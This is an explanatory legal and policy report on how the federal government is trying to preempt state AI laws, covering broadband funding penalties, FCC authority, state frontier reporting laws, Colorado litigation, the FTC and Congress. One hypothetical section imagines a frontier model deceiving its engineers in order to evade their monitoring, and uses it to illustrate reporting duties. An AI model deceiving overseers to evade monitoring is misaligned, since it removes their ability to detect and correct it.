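A federal court can hear a case only if the dispute is ripe, meaning it is concrete enough to decide and waiting would cause hardship. The Transportation Department argued that states had to sign an agreement and lose money before they could sue. McConnell disagreed because the department had settled on the clause and states faced a "direct and immediate dilemma" between accepting it and giving up billions of dollars.

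| Stage | Could a state sue over the penalty? |
|---|---|
| No Policy Notice and no list, as in early December 2026 | Probably not |
| NTIA issues the notice, but Commerce has published no list | Perhaps, if the notice makes clear that a particular law would count |
| NTIA has issued the notice and Commerce has listed the state's law | Probably, because the state must choose between its law and the money |
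| NTIA rejects the state's request or gives the money to others | Yes, but it may be too late to recover the money |

The phrase "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" gives the government a good defense against early lawsuits. In *Building and Construction Trades Department v. Allbaugh* (2002), the D.C. Circuit upheld an executive order partly because it told agencies to act only as far as the law permitted. If section 5(a) never requires anything unlawful, a judge may see no reason to block it before NTIA acts. But in *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that similar wording did not save an order that clearly told officials to withhold grants.

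The phrase would protect a finished Policy Notice much less. Trump's immigration order and Duffy's instructions also included language about staying within the law, but McConnell examined the clause the department had put in its agreements. NTIA would likewise have to defend the exclusion it wrote.

A state might be able to sue earlier over the delay. The statute requires NTIA to commit the BEAD money "in an expedient manner" and to release the remainder after approving a final proposal. A state could ask the court for mandamus, an order that makes an official carry out a clear legal duty. It could also argue that subsection (n) does not apply, because that subsection covers decisions and NTIA has not made one. The agency would reply that it is still working out which uses to approve, and judges rarely grant mandamus when an official has that much discretion.

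### What delay costs a state that wins

In the transportation case, McConnell blocked the clause within weeks of the lawsuit and issued a final ruling after about six months. The states benefited from a favorable court and a government that did not pursue its appeal. A BEAD case would probably take longer, because the parties would first have to argue about subsection (n), and either side could appeal the ruling on that question before a judge considered whether the penalty was lawful.

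Other grant recipients have won rulings without getting their money. Trump cancelled the digital skills grants in May 2025. After ruling in July 2026, Bates said he expected the Commerce Department to reinstate at least $1.25 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Judge Expects Trump Administration to Reinstate Digital Equity Funding* (2026). In September, Tribble reported that rural Americans were still waiting. The climate grants were also protected from termination in early December, but Johansson notes that a separate agreement kept the funds frozen.

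A state could permanently lose its BEAD money if its lawsuit took too long. If a state fails to use its full allocation by the deadline, federal law requires NTIA to redistribute the unused money to other states with approved plans. A listed state would argue that it did not "fail" to use money NTIA had refused to release, but the other states might have spent the money by the time a court agreed. In *City of Houston v. Department of Housing and Urban Development* (1994), the federal appeals court in Washington held that it could not restore a grant after the agency had awarded the money to others. A state would therefore need to ask early for a preliminary injunction requiring NTIA to hold the state's share in reserve.

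Legislators have to vote on AI bills long before courts resolve these questions. Bullock warns that waiting years for BEAD money could discourage some states even if they would eventually win. Small conservative states with large rural populations need the money most, and their leaders also have the most political reason to avoid suing Trump.

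## The proposed federal reporting standard for AI models

Section 6 of the order directs the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, to consider a national rule on what AI developers must report and disclose. The FCC regulates telephone, radio, television and satellite communications. Section 6 involves no grants, and it is the only part of the order that raises the possibility of an agency writing its own binding rule to replace state AI laws.

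### What Carr has to do

Section 6 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, requires Carr to "initiate a proceeding to determine whether to adopt" a standard that preempts conflicting state laws. Carr could comply by opening an inquiry, collecting comments and concluding that the FCC should adopt no standard. The section sets no deadline for completing the proceeding and gives no details of what the standard should contain.

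Under the order, Carr's 90-day deadline runs from the publication of the Commerce list, which is still missing. FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be 'open-minded' on Trump order* (2025) instead counts the 90 days from the order's signing. Carr could start the proceeding without the list, since the order sets only a latest date.

FCC Chair Brendan Carr seemed willing at first, saying in a statement reproduced in Radio Ink's *FCC Chair Praises Trump Order On National AI Standards* that the FCC "welcomes" the president's direction. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 17 December 2025, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked him whether Congress or the administration had the authority to preempt state AI laws. Carr did not answer directly, but said that the FCC would open a proceeding and that he was "open-minded on where that goes." Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission,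 told Klobuchar she was "very dubious" that the FCC had the authority, because the Communications Act does not mention AI.

The commission had three members in 2026, so with Gomez opposed, Carr would need the vote of Olivia Trusty, the other Republican, to adopt a rule.

### The three frontier reporting laws

The order does not name the laws that a federal standard would replace. Bullock thought they probably included California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a similar law, SB 315. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, groups the three together in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) because all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He considers mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

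| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Main targets | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers |
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes |
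| Independent audits | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

The dates and reporting deadlines come from *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the financial news site The Paypers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first of its kind in any state.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for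 each violation. New York's law allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### A hypothetical incident

Suppose that on Monday, 1 March 2027, engineers at a large developer confirm that a frontier model has been deceiving them to get around their monitoring. The deception happened in ordinary use, not in a test designed to provoke it, and it makes a catastrophe materially more likely. This is a critical safety incident under SB 53, and this example assumes that it is also one under New York and Illinois law.

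The company must report to New York by Thursday, 4 March, and to California by Tuesday, 16 March. California would also require it to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Illinois would also expect a report, and from 2028 an independent auditor would examine the company every year.

The company would probably write one report in time for New York's deadline and adapt it for the other states, so there would be less duplicated paperwork than you would expect from the number of laws. The larger burden may be that several regulators can each ask follow-up questions, and several attorneys general can each seek penalties for the same late or misleading report.

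If the FCC adopted a standard that gave developers 30 days to report such an incident to a federal office, whether New York's 72-hour deadline survived would depend on what "conflicting" means. A company can obey both rules by reporting within 72 hours, so they do not conflict in the simplest sense. But courts also find a conflict when a state law obstructs the purpose of a federal one. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim that a carmaker should have installed airbags, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among safety devices. The FCC would have to make a similar argument, for example that hurried reports are unreliable and that it chose 30 days to give companies time to investigate.

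Even then, a standard limited to reporting and disclosure would not obviously displace Illinois's audits or California's whistleblower protections. The company would still face different state rules on those matters.

California's SB 53 already provides a way for developers to meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard, without preemption. The state's Office of Emergency Services must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting, which it can do if the federal rules are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A 30-day reporting deadline probably would not qualify, but a 72-hour deadline might. The administration could therefore spare developers some duplicate reports to California without a fight over FCC authority, but only by accepting rules about as strict as the ones it objects to.

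Any binding federal standard would also raise the First Amendment questions that developers raise about state disclosure laws, because the amendment applies to the FCC as well as to states such as California.

### From an inquiry to an enforceable rule

Opening a proceeding would leave SB 53 and the other laws fully enforceable. Several steps separate it from preemption:

1. **Inquiry.** The FCC publishes a notice of inquiry, which asks questions and proposes nothing. It can skip this step.
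2. **Proposal.** The commissioners vote on a notice of proposed rulemaking, which describes the rule and the legal authority for it.
3. **Comments.** Companies, states and the public respond, and then respond to one another.
4. **Final rule.** A majority of commissioners adopts the rule and answers the significant objections. The BEAD program's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act would not help the FCC here.
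5. **Court review.** States ask a federal appeals court to strike the rule down, and may ask it to suspend the rule in the meantime.
6. **Use against a state law.** A developer cites the rule when a state tries to penalize it, or asks a court to block enforcement.

An FCC proceeding on permits for laying cable gives an idea of how long this takes. The commission opened its inquiry on 30 September 2025 and voted on a proposal on 25 June 2026. The last comments on that proposal were due on 5 November, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026). The first three steps took a little over 13 months, in a field where the FCC has decades of experience.

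If Commerce published its list on 15 December 2026, Carr would have until 15 March 2027 to open the AI proceeding. At the same pace, the comment period on a proposed rule would end in late April 2028. The FCC would then have less than nine months left in Trump's term to write a final rule and defend it in court. Skipping the inquiry could save most of a year, but the commission would have to choose a legal theory without first asking for outside suggestions.

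### Why the FCC probably lacks the authority

In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that the FCC could not dictate how states accounted for the depreciation of telephone equipment when setting local rates, because Congress had not given it that power.

*Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) is closer to the present problem. During Trump's first term, the FCC gave up most of its authority over broadband and barred states from adopting their own net neutrality rules. The federal appeals court in Washington largely upheld the decision to deregulate but struck down the ban on state rules. The court held that where the FCC cannot regulate, it "equally lacks the power to preempt state law." Carr therefore could not displace SB 53 just by declaring a national policy of light regulation for AI. The commission would first need authority to regulate AI developers, which it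 has never claimed to have.

The Communications Act gives the FCC its main powers over telecommunications. The act defines telecommunications as transmitting information of the user's choosing, between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. Unlike a telephone call, a chatbot does not fit this definition, because it composes a new answer.

AI looks more like an "information service", the act's term for offering a capability to generate, store, transform or retrieve information "via telecommunications", and the FCC has much less power over these services. In Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, Harold Feld doubts that AI belongs even in that category. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit ruled that broadband is itself an information service, so Feld reasons that a chatbot reached over broadband is no longer offered "via telecommunications". He finds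 this ironic because the first Trump administration's push to classify broadband that way left Carr with less authority to use against the states.

Feld also considers the FCC's "ancillary" authority, which lets it regulate matters related to those Congress assigned to it when it needs to do so to carry out its assigned work. The commission has used this authority to preempt state regulation of internet telephone service. But in *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), the appeals court in Washington struck down a rule that required television equipment to recognize a copy-protection signal. The rule governed what a device did after it received a broadcast, and the FCC's jurisdiction covered only the transmission. The FCC would face a similar problem with frontier reporting laws, which mostly concern how a company builds, tests and secures a model. Much of that happens before anyone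 sends the model a message.

Other statutes give the FCC little more authority. Section 1302 of the federal communications code directs the FCC to encourage broadband deployment, but in 2018 the commission concluded that the section states a policy and confers no power. During Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department proposed reporting requirements for frontier AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial readiness. Bullock notes that Commerce has traditionally used that authority, and he knows of no equivalent for the FCC.

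Courts have also become less willing to accept creative readings of old statutes. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the general requirement that judges uphold an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. Under its major questions doctrine, the Court also expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), it held that trial judges hearing civil enforcement cases need not follow the FCC's interpretation of a statute. A state might therefore get a second chance to contest the FCC's authority after the deadline for challenging the rule itself has passed.

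Lawrence Spiwak, president of the Phoenix Center, a free-market think tank, strongly supports preempting state AI laws but shares these objections. In a paper that Bullock quotes, he concludes that the FCC is "highly unlikely" to succeed and calls the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility." Feld, who is on the other side of the policy debate, reached the same conclusion, though he added that the current Supreme Court's record of siding with the administration makes any prediction uncertain.

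### The best case for the FCC

The July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that the FCC evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its work. That September, three months before the order, Carr told a Politico conference that section 253 of the Communications Act lets the commission step in when a state blocks "modern infrastructure". Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) reported that outside experts thought the FCC's authority over AI was unclear at best, and cited a Congressional Research Service warning that its power to preempt was "not boundless".

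Section 253 bars state and local requirements that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" any company's ability to provide a telecommunications service. It does not mention modern infrastructure. In 2018 the FCC decided that a requirement has a prohibitive effect if it "materially inhibits" a company's ability to compete, even if the company can still operate. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit upheld most of the rules based on that test.

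On 30 September 2025, the FCC sought public comment on the theory. Its inquiry on cable permits asked, in one sentence, whether it should consider if state or local laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" were effectively prohibiting telecommunications service. A companion proposal on wireless networks went further and asked commenters to "provide legal theories" for preempting such laws, according to HWG LLP's *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025).

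The best available argument, made by business groups, is that telecommunications companies increasingly need AI to run their networks. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for internet and telecommunications companies, asked the FCC to consider restrictions on AI as well as construction permits. It listed uses such as detecting spam and fraud, routing calls, and automating customer service. Crenshaw (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, added network management and self-repairing systems. If a state required a phone company to get approval before using AI to route calls, the FCC could plausibly say that the state was inhibiting a telecommunications service.

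The section 253 argument is reasonable for a few state laws, but not for frontier reporting laws. SB 53 regulates companies that train powerful models, so a phone company that uses one does not have to publish a framework. To apply section 253, the FCC would have to show that the cost of reporting made a developer raise its prices or withhold a model, and that this materially inhibited someone's telephone service. The Ninth Circuit has required an actual or effective prohibition, not the mere possibility of one. Section 253 also protects competitively neutral requirements that a state needs for public safety or consumer rights, and California would argue that SB 53 is such a requirement.

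An even more basic difficulty is that section 253 lets the FCC block state rules but not write new ones for AI developers. The commission can stop a state from enforcing a requirement "to the extent necessary" to correct a violation. Even if it won on every disputed point, it could block SB 53 but could not use section 253 to create the federal reporting standard that the order describes.

### The states' reply

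On 17 December 2025, the day of Carr's Senate hearing, the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia answered the business groups in the California Attorney General's *Reply Comments of the States* (2025). Two of them, from Tennessee and Utah, were Republicans, as Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) noted. New York's attorney general did not sign, although Governor Hochul was about to sign the RAISE Act.

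The attorneys general objected first that the FCC had not defined AI. They described it as a kind of software found in shopping sites, medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, and pointed out that the business groups had not defined it either. They argued that the FCC's apparent theory would let it stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who electronically filed a brief full of citations invented by a chatbot. The example is far-fetched, but the inquiry had a real gap, because the FCC did not indicate which state laws it had in mind or how any of them had affected a network.

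They also argued that AI is an information service, which section 253 does not cover. In their view, AI companies use telecommunications and do not threaten its deployment. Their constitutional argument was that the Communications Act lacks the "unmistakably clear" language the Supreme Court requires before a federal law upsets the usual balance between federal and state power. They feared that section 253's exception for safety and consumer protection would do little to protect state laws, because each state would have to prove that its law qualified.

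The privacy group EPIC and two allied organizations also filed in opposition, arguing that Congress had never given the FCC this jurisdiction (EPIC, 2026). The following month, attorneys general made the same argument in the wireless proceeding (*Docket 25 276 Reply Comments*, 2026). California Attorney General Rob Bonta called the FCC's questions "a dangerous overreach" in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

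These filings responded to the September inquiry about removing state laws that hinder networks. Section 6 concerns creating a federal disclosure standard, so the FCC would need to issue a new notice and collect new comments. The states' main argument would still apply almost unchanged.

### What the FCC did next

The FCC's next step on cable permits, its June 2026 proposal *Build America* (2026), did not develop the AI idea. It would presume that a state or city breaks the law if it takes more than 120 days to act on an application, and it would limit fees to roughly the government's cost of handling the application. The FCC's summary of what its September inquiry had asked mentioned delays, fees, payments in kind and networks that carry several services, but not AI laws.

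The FCC has given no public explanation. It may have taken the objections seriously, or it may have been saving the subject for the proceeding the order requires. Davis Wright Tremaine saw some caution about preemption in the final text, because the commissioners had dropped a plan to let agency staff decide novel preemption petitions. But the commissioners also added state limits on broadband prices as an example of a rule that might be presumptively unlawful, and they are still considering whether to open cases against particular state and local requirements on their own initiative. They could open such a case against an AI law that directly restricted phone companies, without waiting for Commerce.

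By early December 2026, almost a year after Carr promised a proceeding, there was no report that he had opened one under section 6. The New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect within weeks, so developers had to prepare to comply with them whatever the FCC decided.

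## Lawsuits, the FTC and Congress alongside the funding threat

The administration got further in court than with funding conditions or the FCC. The Justice Department set up the AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026 and joined a private lawsuit against Colorado's SB 205 in April. Three days later, a judge approved an agreed pause in the law's enforcement.

The order, quoted in Jung's WLF paper, lets the Task Force sue over state laws that "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce", conflict with existing federal regulations, or are "otherwise unlawful". Few federal regulations deal with AI, so such conflicts will be rare. The commerce argument could apply to almost any state AI law, because developers usually sell the same model nationwide.

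### The interstate commerce theory

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that state laws affecting commerce have limits even when Congress has passed no law on the subject, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or directly control business that takes place entirely elsewhere. Under a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), it also may not place a burden on interstate commerce that is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits.

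State AI laws rarely discriminate against out-of-state companies. California's laws fall heavily on companies based there, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The Task Force would therefore have to argue mainly that state laws have effects outside the state or burden interstate commerce excessively, and *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made both arguments harder to win.

In that case, California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small pens. Californians buy almost all their pork from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the idea that a law is almost always invalid if it has practical effects in other states. It also dismissed, by 5–4, the claim that the law's burden was excessive. Some justices in the majority thought the producers had not alleged a substantial burden,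 and some thought judges could not weigh economic costs against moral concerns about animals.

An AI developer is in much the same position as the pork producers. Following California's rules everywhere may be cheaper than making a separate product for California, but California is still regulating what the developer sells there. The Task Force has two possible arguments left after *Ross*. A footnote distinguishes laws that directly regulate transactions by people "with no connection to the State", and a majority of the justices still accepted some form of the *Pike* test.

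### What Colorado's SB 205 required

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 205 on 17 May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make or substantially influence important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, health care and education. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) sets out the main duties:

- Developers had to take reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.
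- They had to disclose how they managed those risks, and report to the attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had caused discrimination or probably had.
- Companies using the systems had to adopt risk-management policies and carry out impact assessments.
- Consumers had to be told when they were dealing with an AI system.

The attorney general could seek penalties of $20,000 per violation.

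SB 205 defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of characteristics such as race, sex or age. A central issue in the lawsuit was the law's exception for expanding "an applicant, customer, or participant pool" to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

### xAI's lawsuit and the federal intervention

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026. It argued that SB 205 would force it to change what its chatbot, Grok, says about controversial subjects, in violation of the First Amendment. It also called the law unconstitutionally vague and argued that the diversity exception denied people equal protection.

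Two of xAI's six claims relied on the commerce theory. SB 205 protected Colorado residents wherever they were, so xAI gave the example of a resident visiting a clinic in another state. If the clinic used Grok to make a medical decision about the resident, xAI could be liable in Colorado for a transaction that took place entirely elsewhere.

The example only partly fits the first opening in *Ross*. SB 205 applied to developers "doing business in" Colorado, and xAI acknowledges that it has customers there, so it is hard to describe the company as having no connection to the state. A court could also address the clinic example by blocking the law only for transactions outside Colorado.

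xAI argued in its balancing claim that SB 205 would force it to alter Grok nationwide, and perhaps retrain it, for a speculative benefit. It quoted the White House's warnings about a "patchwork" of state laws as evidence of the burden. The president's order could not strike down SB 205, but it gave xAI material for its lawsuit against the law.

The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, Colorado did not object, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted the request the same day. He relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which lets the federal government join an equal protection case if the attorney general certifies that it is of general public importance.

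The department's own claim was therefore about equal protection, not interstate commerce. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) objected that SB 205 required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity. It argued in its complaint that companies afraid of liability would adjust their systems by race or sex until the differences disappeared.

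Both parts of that argument are open to challenge. The exception covered widening a pool of applicants or customers, for example by advertising a job in more places, but it did not plainly allow a company to favor some applicants over others once they had applied. Federal law has also long restricted employment and housing practices that have an unjustified disparate impact. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld such claims under the Fair Housing Act, though it warned against using them to impose quotas. The department would need to explain why Colorado's version was unconstitutional if the federal ones are not.

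### The pause in enforcement

The parties had also asked for a pause on 24 April, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved it on 27 April. The docket shows that Colorado agreed to the pause and that no judge has ruled on whether SB 205 was constitutional. Jung overstates this result by describing it as the Task Force's first win and writing that the court "fully blocked enforcement".

The terms are nevertheless generous to AI companies. The attorney general may not start an investigation or enforcement action over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules to file that request. The pause also applies to companies other than xAI and to any replacement law that Colorado enacted in the same legislative session.

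Suppose Colorado adopts its rules on 15 December 2026. xAI would have until 12 January 2027 to file its request. If the court denied the request on 31 March, the attorney general could act on violations that occurred from 15 April onward, but not on earlier ones.

### How much the lawsuit contributed to the repeal

Colorado replaced SB 205 less than three weeks after the pause. But state leaders had wanted to change the law since shortly after Polis signed it, as xAI's own complaint shows.

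| Date | Colorado's efforts to change the law | The lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Polis, Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, announce that they want to revise it | |
| May 2025 | Polis, Weiser and others ask legislators to delay it until January 2027 | |
| August 2025 | Legislators postpone it to 30 June 2026 | |
| 9 April 2026 | | xAI sues |
| 24 April 2026 | | The Justice Department joins, and the parties request a pause |
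| 27 April 2026 | | Chung approves the pause |
| 1 May 2026 | Legislators introduce the replacement, SB 189 | |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs SB 189 | |

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the lawsuit prompted legislators to amend SB 205. When xAI sued, they had not introduced a bill to amend it that session. They introduced one four days after the pause, and both chambers passed it by 9 May, according to the law firm Proskauer.

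However, the session was due to end in the second week of May and SB 205 to take effect on 30 June, so legislators who wanted to change the law had little time left with or without a lawsuit. The pause made waiting safer, because it protected companies from enforcement after June. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes the replacement as years in the making and reports broad bipartisan support. Rodriguez, who had introduced SB 205, also sponsored SB 189.

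The lawsuit probably added urgency and may have influenced the wording. But Colorado would probably have rewritten or postponed SB 205 anyway, so its repeal is weak evidence that federal pressure can make a state abandon a law it wants to keep.

The new law still regulates AI. It covers technology that processes personal data to make, guide or assist decisions about individuals. Companies have duties on transparency, documentation and consumer rights when such tools "materially influence" an important decision (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

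The lawsuit's clearest effect may be on this replacement, because the pause could leave it unenforced for months. Weiser's office published draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of companies' duties. The office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". As of 16 November, the docket showed no request for a preliminary injunction.

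### Later Justice Department action

There were no reports by early December that the Task Force had filed its own lawsuit against a state AI law. In August, the Justice Department did support xAI in a challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest. Such a statement gives the court the government's views but does not make the government a party, so the government cannot seek an injunction or appeal.

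*Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that in November the department created another AI task force, which coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. It is also the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Its stated purpose differs from the Litigation Task Force's.

Jung points out that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time and that the department will have a harder time without a private plaintiff such as xAI. The civil rights route it used in Colorado would not suit a challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since neither is about discrimination. The department would need another basis for suing, and the commerce theory would have to overcome *Ross*.

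### The FTC's proposed policy statement

Section 7 of the order asked the FTC for a policy statement on deceptive AI outputs, which was meant to create a conflict between state AI laws and existing federal law. The agency promised a statement "very soon" in April 2026 and published a proposal on 1 July.

The FTC reasons that AI companies make explicit and implicit promises about how well their systems work. A company that secretly distorts outputs for ideological reasons could break those promises and deceive its customers. If a state law pushes a company to do this, the FTC considers the law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that companies risk federal enforcement if they "alter or steer" outputs to comply with state laws.

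The word "undisclosed" in the FTC's theory weakens the preemption argument. Suppose a developer adjusts a hiring tool to comply with Colorado law. Employers who expect raw predictions may be deceived if the developer hides the adjustment, but if its contract explains the change, they know what they are buying. The developer can then obey both Colorado law and the federal ban on deception, which leaves little conflict for a court to resolve.

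A policy statement also cannot settle the question by itself. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's announcement that its labeling rules preempted certain state lawsuits. The FTC's view would matter most to companies, which might stop making adjustments for fear of an investigation. Either the state or the federal government could penalize a company while the courts decided which was right.

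*EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) urges the agency to withdraw the proposal and focus on protecting consumers, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects to the government judging AI outputs. *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), from the technology blog Techdirt, also objects on First Amendment grounds and complains that the proposal identifies no consumer who was deceived. It compares the plan to the FTC's 1978 attempt to restrict television advertising of sugary foods to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers.

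The administration's free-speech arguments against Colorado could also be used against the FTC. xAI's complaint quotes *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court warned against letting the government change private speech to suit its idea of balance. A developer could cite the same passage if the FTC penalized it for a model's political slant, although the First Amendment does not protect deceptive advertising.

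Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the proposal's main example, SB 205, in May. Both sitting commissioners voted to seek comments, and the comment period closed on 31 July. No final statement had been reported by early December.

### The White House framework and the bills in Congress

Congress could preempt state AI laws without relying on any of these legal theories. In March 2026, the White House released its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, in which it recommended that Congress "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". Jung saw this as a shift in strategy from executive action toward legislation.

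| Proposal | Sponsors | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, draft released in March 2026 | Marsha Blackburn, Republican | Preempts laws that conflict with the bill |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, introduced in the Senate | Todd Young, Republican, and Maria Cantwell, Democrat | No direct ban, but gives a federal AI center a permanent legal basis and has it help develop voluntary best practices |
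| Great American AI Act, draft released in June 2026 | Jay Obernolte, Republican, and Lori Trahan, Democrat | Bars laws aimed at AI model development for three years |

Blackburn and Cantwell both opposed the 2025 moratorium but now support some kind of national standard. Jung thinks the Young–Cantwell bill could lead to preemption by letting federal agencies take over the whole field, but that seems unlikely because the bill relies on voluntary practices.

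The House draft is the closest to a compromise. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, states could not make or enforce laws targeting model development. The draft would probably suspend much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It preserves state rules on how people use AI, so it would probably leave Colorado's new law largely alone.

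Even so, a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", and one of its leaders, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, denounced all attempts at preemption. Anthropic argued that courts should interpret any preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in favor of the states.

As of early December, there were no reports that Congress had passed any of the three proposals. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then take control, so any later attempt at preemption will need their support.

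### Comparing the levers

The levers differ most in who has to sue. The Justice Department must do so to stop a state law, but if a state loses funding, it has to go to court itself to get the money back.

| Lever | Cost to the federal government | Laws it can reach | Speed | Must a court agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband penalty | Little money, but complaints from rural states | All listed laws at once | Fast once NTIA and Commerce act | No, unless the state sues |
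| Other grant conditions | Staff time for each program | Any conflicting law in a state that wants the grant | At the next award | No, unless the state sues |
| Lawsuits | Lawyers' time, possibly for years | Usually one at a time | Weeks for an agreed pause, often years for a judgment | Yes, unless the state gives in |
| FTC statement | Little until the agency brings a case | Laws that affect the accuracy of outputs | Companies may react at once | Yes, to override a state law |
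| FCC standard | A long rulemaking | Conflicting reporting and disclosure laws | Probably two years or more | In practice, yes |
| Act of Congress | Political concessions | Every law it covers | On the date Congress sets | No, though courts would interpret it |

Only the lawsuits have affected enforcement, although in theory the funding levers are fast, apply broadly and take little effort to use. The lawsuits have had more effect partly because a private company did much of the work on them. xAI wrote the 75-page complaint and chose the court, and the Justice Department joined fifteen days later.

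### How a pending lawsuit could put grants at risk

Section 5(b) covers laws that the Task Force has challenged, so a lawsuit can support the funding threat before a judge has ruled. The Justice Department could file a weak case under the commerce theory, and an agency could then cite that case when asking the state for a non-enforcement agreement.

The Colorado case shows how uncertain the trigger is. The department's announcement of its intervention quotes the heads of the Civil Rights and Civil divisions and does not mention the Task Force, although Jung credits the Task Force with the case. Colorado could argue that this was not a Task Force challenge, or that the federal complaint concerns SB 205 and not its replacement. Minnesota could argue that a statement of interest is not a challenge at all. None of these arguments would fully protect a state, because section 5(b) is not limited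 to challenged laws.

A state in Colorado's position might also find a non-enforcement agreement easier to accept, since the court-approved pause already stops it from enforcing the law. But the pause ends soon after a ruling on the injunction, while the agreement would last as long as the grant. If Colorado signed one for a three-year grant and then defeated xAI in the first year, it still couldn't enforce the law for at least two more years without risking the money.

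## How states responded and whether the threat changed their laws

No state had lost money under the order by early December 2026, so the funding threat could change state law only by making legislators fear losing money later. This happened in Louisiana, where two legislators cited federal money as their reason for dropping AI bills. Elsewhere, the White House usually contacted Republican legislators about a particular bill, which makes it hard to tell whether they feared losing money or were reluctant to oppose the president.

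### What a legislature stands to lose

A legislator considering an AI bill can estimate the broadband money it puts at risk:

expected loss = added chance of being listed × (chance of losing the money for good × the money + chance of recovering it late × the cost of the delay)

The formula uses the *added* chance because a state loses all its non-deployment funds if even one of its laws is listed. A state that already has a law Commerce will probably list therefore risks little more by passing another.

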